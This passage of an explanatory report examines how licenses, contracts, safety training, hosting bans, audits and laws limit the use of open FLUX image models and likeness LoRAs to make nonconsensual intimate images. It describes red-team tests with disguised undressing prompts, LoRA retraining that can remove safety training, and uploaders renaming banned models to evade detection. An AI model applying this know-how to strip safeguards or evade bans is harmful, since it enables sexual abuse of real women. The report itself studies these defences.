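The company mentions sending takedown requests only to organizations or sites that it can contact. A ban affects customers of the hosted service and developers who rely on the company's cooperation, but it can't disable a model on somebody's computer. In the same post, the company acknowledges that people can run open models without the developer's oversight and that it can't withdraw every copy after release. It argues that several layers of protection, including the license, can together prevent widespread misuse.

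Some developers follow the terms voluntarily. One added the FLUX.1 [dev] license for its FLUX-based models, as recorded in Hugging Face's *Update LICENSE.md*. Honest users can learn the rules from such edits, but an anonymous uploader who wants to make NCII has little reason to follow them.

### Enforcement against businesses

A business that wants to make money with a [dev] model has to identify itself and pay. Black Forest Labs' *Overview & Pricing* (2025) lists a standard price of $999 a month for up to 100,000 images, plus one cent for each additional image. At that rate, a service that makes 500,000 images a month would pay $4,999.

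The commercial contract gives Black Forest Labs much more control than the free license does. Under the *EU Self-Hosted Commercial License Terms* (2026), a customer may build derivatives into its own application but may not distribute them separately. It must filter or review the images, and Black Forest Labs can, within reason, require particular filters. The customer must also report how many images it makes, or install tracking software if Black Forest Labs asks. When the license ends, it must delete the models and all derivatives from its systems. Black Forest Labs knows who its customers are, so it can sue one that ignores these terms, and that customer also risks losing its product.

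Such a business can pass the restrictions on to its own customers. Invoke's *Flux [dev] Model Commercial Use Terms* allow customers of the image-generation service to use FLUX only through Invoke. Customers can publish their pictures but get no license to the weights of the model or any derivative, so these terms give a customer who trains a LoRA there no right to share the file on a hosting platform.

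Contract law could also help Black Forest Labs act against a commercial nudification site that runs a [dev] model without paying. The company would need to prove only that the site earns money with the model, not that a particular woman refused consent. Finding out which model the site uses would be difficult, because its pictures don't show that and the operator has no reason to disclose it. If the model is FLUX.1 [schnell] or FLUX.2 [klein] 4B, the site doesn't need a commercial license, and Black Forest Labs would need another ground for a claim.

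## How far do safeguards in the model, hosting rules and laws limit misuse?

FLUX.2 models, at least as Black Forest Labs releases them, resist requests for nonconsensual intimate images much better than competing open models do. The company's tests did not cover fine-tunes or LoRAs, which can change that behavior. Hosting bans have made models trained to depict real people harder to find, but copies still circulate. Most of the new laws deal with finished images or with services that digitally undress people in photos, and few clearly apply to a file that only lets a model reproduce a particular person's face.

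### Safety training and the Cinder tests

A safeguard in the weights affects everyone who runs the model, including people who never read the license. Black Forest Labs said in February 2026 that it builds these safeguards in two stages. Before training, it removes several categories of nude and pornographic pictures from the data, along with known child sexual abuse material (CSAM). A model trained on few pictures of naked bodies should be worse at generating nudity. Later, the company fine-tunes the model in several rounds to suppress certain concepts. Someone who asks the finished model to undress a person in a photograph may get a picture that doesn't match the request, or one in which the body is cropped or hidden.

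The company did similar work on FLUX.1 Kontext in 2025. Its account, reproduced in NVIDIA's *FLUX.1 Kontext*, mentions outside tests of 21 checkpoints (copies of a model saved at different stages of training). The account describes the final versions as having "very high resilience" but gives no figures.

Before releasing its five open FLUX.2 models, Black Forest Labs asked Cinder, an outside company, to try to make them produce prohibited images and to run the same tests on leading open models from other developers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. Some of Cinder's roughly 3,800 prompts asked openly for prohibited images, and others disguised the request. In some cases the testers supplied a photograph of a clothed person for the model to undress. Human labelers then classified the results. To decide whether an image was potential non-consensual intimate imagery (NCII), they considered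 factors including whether it showed someone undressed and whether that person was still identifiable.

The FLUX.2 models produced less than a tenth as many violations as other popular open models, and 77–98% fewer than their own checkpoints from before the safety training. The small [klein] models, which people are most likely to run at home, did best.

Black Forest Labs published the rates only relative to the worst model, Tencent's Hunyuan Image 3.0, so the results don't show how often any model produced prohibited images. If Hunyuan did so for half of the prompts, a model with a tenth of its rate would do so for one prompt in 20. If Hunyuan's rate was 5%, the other model's would be one in 200. The difference matters because someone running a model at home can try as many prompts as they like. Cinder also used only text prompts to test models that can't edit pictures, so not every model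 faced the same attacks. And Black Forest Labs chose the tester and decided what to publish. Still, a tenfold gap is large enough that it probably reflects a real difference between the models.

### Retraining

Black Forest Labs acknowledges that the evaluation "could not directly measure robustness to adversarial modification", meaning attempts to remove the safeguards with a fine-tune or a LoRA. The company predicts, plausibly, that the safeguards will increase the expertise, data and computing power needed to remove them.

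Safety training is probably easier to undo than data filtering. A LoRA adds its correction to the same kind of weights that safety training adjusted, so it can push the model back toward whatever the company suppressed. If filtering kept the model from ever learning to draw something, the model has to be taught from new pictures, which may take more images or a full fine-tune. But explicit pictures are plentiful, and once one person has done the work, everyone else can download the result.

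People adapted the first generation of FLUX models to make sexual images. Hawkins and colleagues counted 208 such variants at the end of 2024. Those variants predate Kontext and FLUX.2, so they don't show how much harder it has become to make them.

Safety training of this kind also doesn't prevent people from making a likeness model without sexual content. In the model card for Black Forest Labs' *FLUX.2 [klein] 4B Base*, the company recommends the model for fine-tuning and LoRA training. The card showed 229,349 downloads in the previous month. The company lists NCII among the prohibited uses, but also states that nothing in the card restricts the Apache 2.0 license.

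A content filter can catch some of the output that the weights don't prevent. Further tests with Cinder suggested that ordinary moderation software could nearly eliminate the remaining violations. For the 4B version of [klein], Black Forest Labs encourages filters but doesn't require them. For Kontext [dev], it reserves the right to check at random whether known businesses using the model have a filter or a review process.

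### Civitai's ban and the copies

Most people would rather download a likeness model than train one, and until May 2025 Civitai was the obvious place to find one. That month the site banned models and images of real people, according to 404 Media's *Civitai Ban of Real People Content Deals Major Blow*. In the announcement quoted by 404 Media, Civitai called the change "a requirement to continue conversations with specialist payment partners" and said it had to finish within the week. It also cited new AI laws in the United States and Europe, and told users that it had to comply to keep offering them ways to earn money. The one-week deadline suggests that the payment companies were a more urgent concern than the laws.

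Payment companies had influence over Civitai that Black Forest Labs lacks, because the site needed them to process its sales. They have little influence over the people who make the models, most of whom earned almost nothing from their work.

The ban applied even if the person had consented or the model had no sexual purpose. Two of the deleted models depicted Vladimir Putin, and people may well have wanted to use them for satire. Civitai said it was working with other companies on standards for verifying consent, which could allow some likeness models to return.

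Civitai gave uploaders a short period before it deleted at least 50,000 likeness models, and users organized on the chat service Discord to save copies. In July 2025, 404 Media's *Hugging Face Is Hosting 5,000 Nonconsensual AI Models of Real People* reported that more than 5,000 of the banned models had reappeared on Hugging Face. The uploaders had given them generic names such as "Test model" so that a search for an actress's name wouldn't find them. A separate website matched the original names to the disguised copies.

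The reporter used Wagner and Cetinic's list of deleted models to find the copies. The 5,000 figure is about a tenth of what Civitai deleted, but it is a minimum because people were still adding files and nobody can count private copies. Neither figure is broken down by base model, so the number of FLUX LoRAs among the copies is unknown.

The list included each file's hash, a code calculated from the file's contents that stays the same if someone renames the file. Hugging Face could use such a list to find exact copies automatically, but it would miss altered copies.

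Hugging Face didn't answer 404 Media's questions. A week later, the news site Transformer sent the company links to models intended for making sexual images of celebrities, including one with a teenage-looking likeness of an actress. According to Transformer's *Why is Hugging Face hosting tools to make deepfake porn*, the company removed some but not all of them and did not ban the most prolific uploaders. A Hugging Face spokesperson said its team was always working to identify content that broke the rules and asked people to report it. Most of those LoRAs were for two pornographic image generators, and the article doesn't connect them with FLUX.

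The wording of the rules is part of the difficulty. Hugging Face prohibits sexual content "created without explicit consent", according to ConductAtlas' *Hugging Face Content Policy*, but a LoRA that reproduces a face is not itself sexual content. The code-sharing site GitHub has a broader rule. Its *Synthetic media and AI tools* prohibits projects that are designed for making NCII or that encourage it, and the company considers how a project is configured and marketed. That would cover a LoRA with "(18+)" in its title, but it might not cover one called "Test model" with no description.

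### The audit of Hugging Face

Hugging Face also hosts "Spaces", demos that users build and anyone can open in a browser, so people can run models without a suitable computer of their own. *Unmoderated by Design*, by Bouchaud and Semenzin (2026) for the watchdog AI Forensics, examined how well these demos prevent NCII.

Researchers used a language model to review the source code of popular Hugging Face Spaces that produce images or video. About 3% checked the finished output, and none checked prompts or uploaded pictures. The review covered only the Spaces' own code, so it could have missed filters on outside services that handle their requests.

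The researchers gave nine leading tools an AI-generated picture of a woman and one plain, undisguised request to undress her, and seven did so. Stan notes that mainstream tools such as ChatGPT and Gemini refuse such requests. Bouchaud and Semenzin don't attribute their results to FLUX, so the audit neither confirms nor contradicts the Cinder tests.

To find out what people ask for, the researchers ran their own image-editing Spaces for a week. These recorded each request and returned an error message instead of a picture. Of 1,081 different requests, 73% were sexual. Of the sexual requests, 83% were attempts to undress or otherwise sexualize a person in an uploaded picture, or about three in five of all requests. Women were the targets in 95% of these attempts, and 6.7% of all sexual requests involved a minor.

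Only 3.6% of the requests involved a recognizable person, whereas the likeness models on Civitai mostly depicted celebrities. A LoRA takes a set of photographs and some effort to make, and its maker usually wants other people to download it, which probably favors celebrities. An editing tool needs only one picture, so its users can upload one of a colleague or a neighbor. Some of the uploaded pictures may have been AI-generated, and the researchers couldn't tell how many showed real people.

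The researchers call the 73% a lower bound because they hadn't advertised the Spaces for sexual use, but this is debatable. For privacy reasons, they recorded no accounts or addresses, so the figure counts requests, not people. Someone who received an error message may have reworded the request and tried again, and each new wording would have counted separately. If people with sexual requests retried more often than people who wanted to restore an old photograph, the figure would overstate their share.

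Two days after *WIRED* reported the audit, Senator Margaret Hassan wrote to Hugging Face to ask how it reviews Spaces, how many it had removed and how a victim can report one. Her letter of 30 July, from the Joint Economic Committee (2026) of the US Congress, asked for answers by 20 August. It also cites the company's response to *WIRED*. Hugging Face had acknowledged a "gap" in some developers' use of safeguards and said it was working on the problem, but maintained that filtering prompts or scanning outputs across the whole platform was not technically possible. In France, Sarah El Haïry, the high commissioner for children, referred the matter to the European Commission, the media regulator Arcom and the police reporting service Pharos, according to *Hugging Face confronté au problème des modèles IA* (Loupia, 2026).

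AI Forensics answered the technical objection in August with *Automated Detection of NCII Capability* (Bouchaud and Faddoul, 2026), which describes a program that looks for Spaces capable of undressing people. The program checks a Space's output for sexual content and for whether the face still matches the person in the original picture. Of the 55 most popular image-editing Spaces, 83% used a framework that usually lets other programs send requests, so most of them can be tested this way. The program found several that could undress people. It can miss pictures that sexualize someone who remains dressed, and the cutoff for a matching face is arbitrary.

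Hugging Face and AI Forensics may both be right, since testing a demo occasionally is much easier than scanning everything it produces. The same test would work less well on a stored LoRA, because Hugging Face would first have to load the file with the right base model and guess which prompt produces the person's face. It would also have no original photograph to compare with the result. Software that recognizes celebrities could identify an actress without one, but not a private person.

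### What the laws cover

Sharing NCII is the act the laws cover best. The US Take It Down Act, in force since May 2025, makes it a federal crime to knowingly publish intimate images of a person without their consent, including AI-made ones. The UK also bans sharing such images without consent. A 2024 EU directive on violence against women gives member states until June 2027 to make it a crime to produce sexual fakes and then make them public.

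The rules differ more when the maker keeps the picture private. The Take It Down Act covers publishing and threats to publish, so it doesn't apply to a fake nude of an adult that never leaves the maker's computer. The EU directive doesn't require countries to punish that either. In Britain, making such an image of an adult without consent has been an offense since February 2026, even if nobody else sees it, although police can enforce the law only if they learn that the picture exists.

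Since May 2026, the US Take It Down Act has required platforms to remove an intimate image within 48 hours of a valid request. That month the subscription site Fanvue introduced a single route for such requests, and its *New Policy* (2026) cites both the American law and Britain's Crime and Policing Act 2026. These duties help with pictures more than with models. A woman could demand the removal of sexual sample images from a LoRA's download page, but the US Act gives her no clear right to have the LoRA file deleted, because the file is not an intimate image. A bill in the US Senate would require platforms to remove unauthorized deepfakes, sexual or not. It passed the Judiciary Committee in June 2026, according to Roll Call's *AI deepfakes bill advanced by Senate Judiciary Committee* (2026).

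Transformer reported in July 2025 that neither the US nor the UK had explicitly banned distributing tools for making non-consensual intimate images. British ministers said in January 2026 that they would outlaw nudification tools, but a ban on software for undressing people would not clearly cover a LoRA that reproduces a person's likeness.

The EU has gone furthest, with an amendment to its AI Act. According to Bouchaud and Semenzin, it prohibits AI systems designed to create non-consensual intimate images (NCII), as well as systems without reasonable safeguards against them. *EU AI Act* (2026), a post by the face-recognition company CaraComp, gives 2 December 2026 as the date from which companies may no longer sell or run nudification tools in the EU. The ban doesn't remove pictures already online. On 5 December, three days after it took effect, it was too new to have been tested in court.

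The ban's clause on safeguards could matter more for open models than its clause on purpose. A browser demo that runs an image-editing model without a filter appears to fall clearly under the ban. Black Forest Labs can argue that FLUX.2's safety training is a reasonable safeguard. Derivatives are harder to classify. The AI Act treats a model as a component of an AI system, and a LoRA is only an addition to a model, so an uploader could argue that the ban doesn't cover the file. A likeness LoRA and an explicit LoRA may also each have a lawful use when considered separately.

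It is also unclear whether the ban applies to someone who combines the two at home. Bouchaud and Semenzin write that it targets both companies and users who create NCII. But the AI Act's duties for users generally do not apply to individuals who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes.

Authorities can act more easily against organizations and public websites. New York, for example, seized 12 deepfake sites in September 2026. But closures have had limited effect. MrDeepFakes has shut down, yet Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* describes commercial nudification services as "as entrenched as ever".
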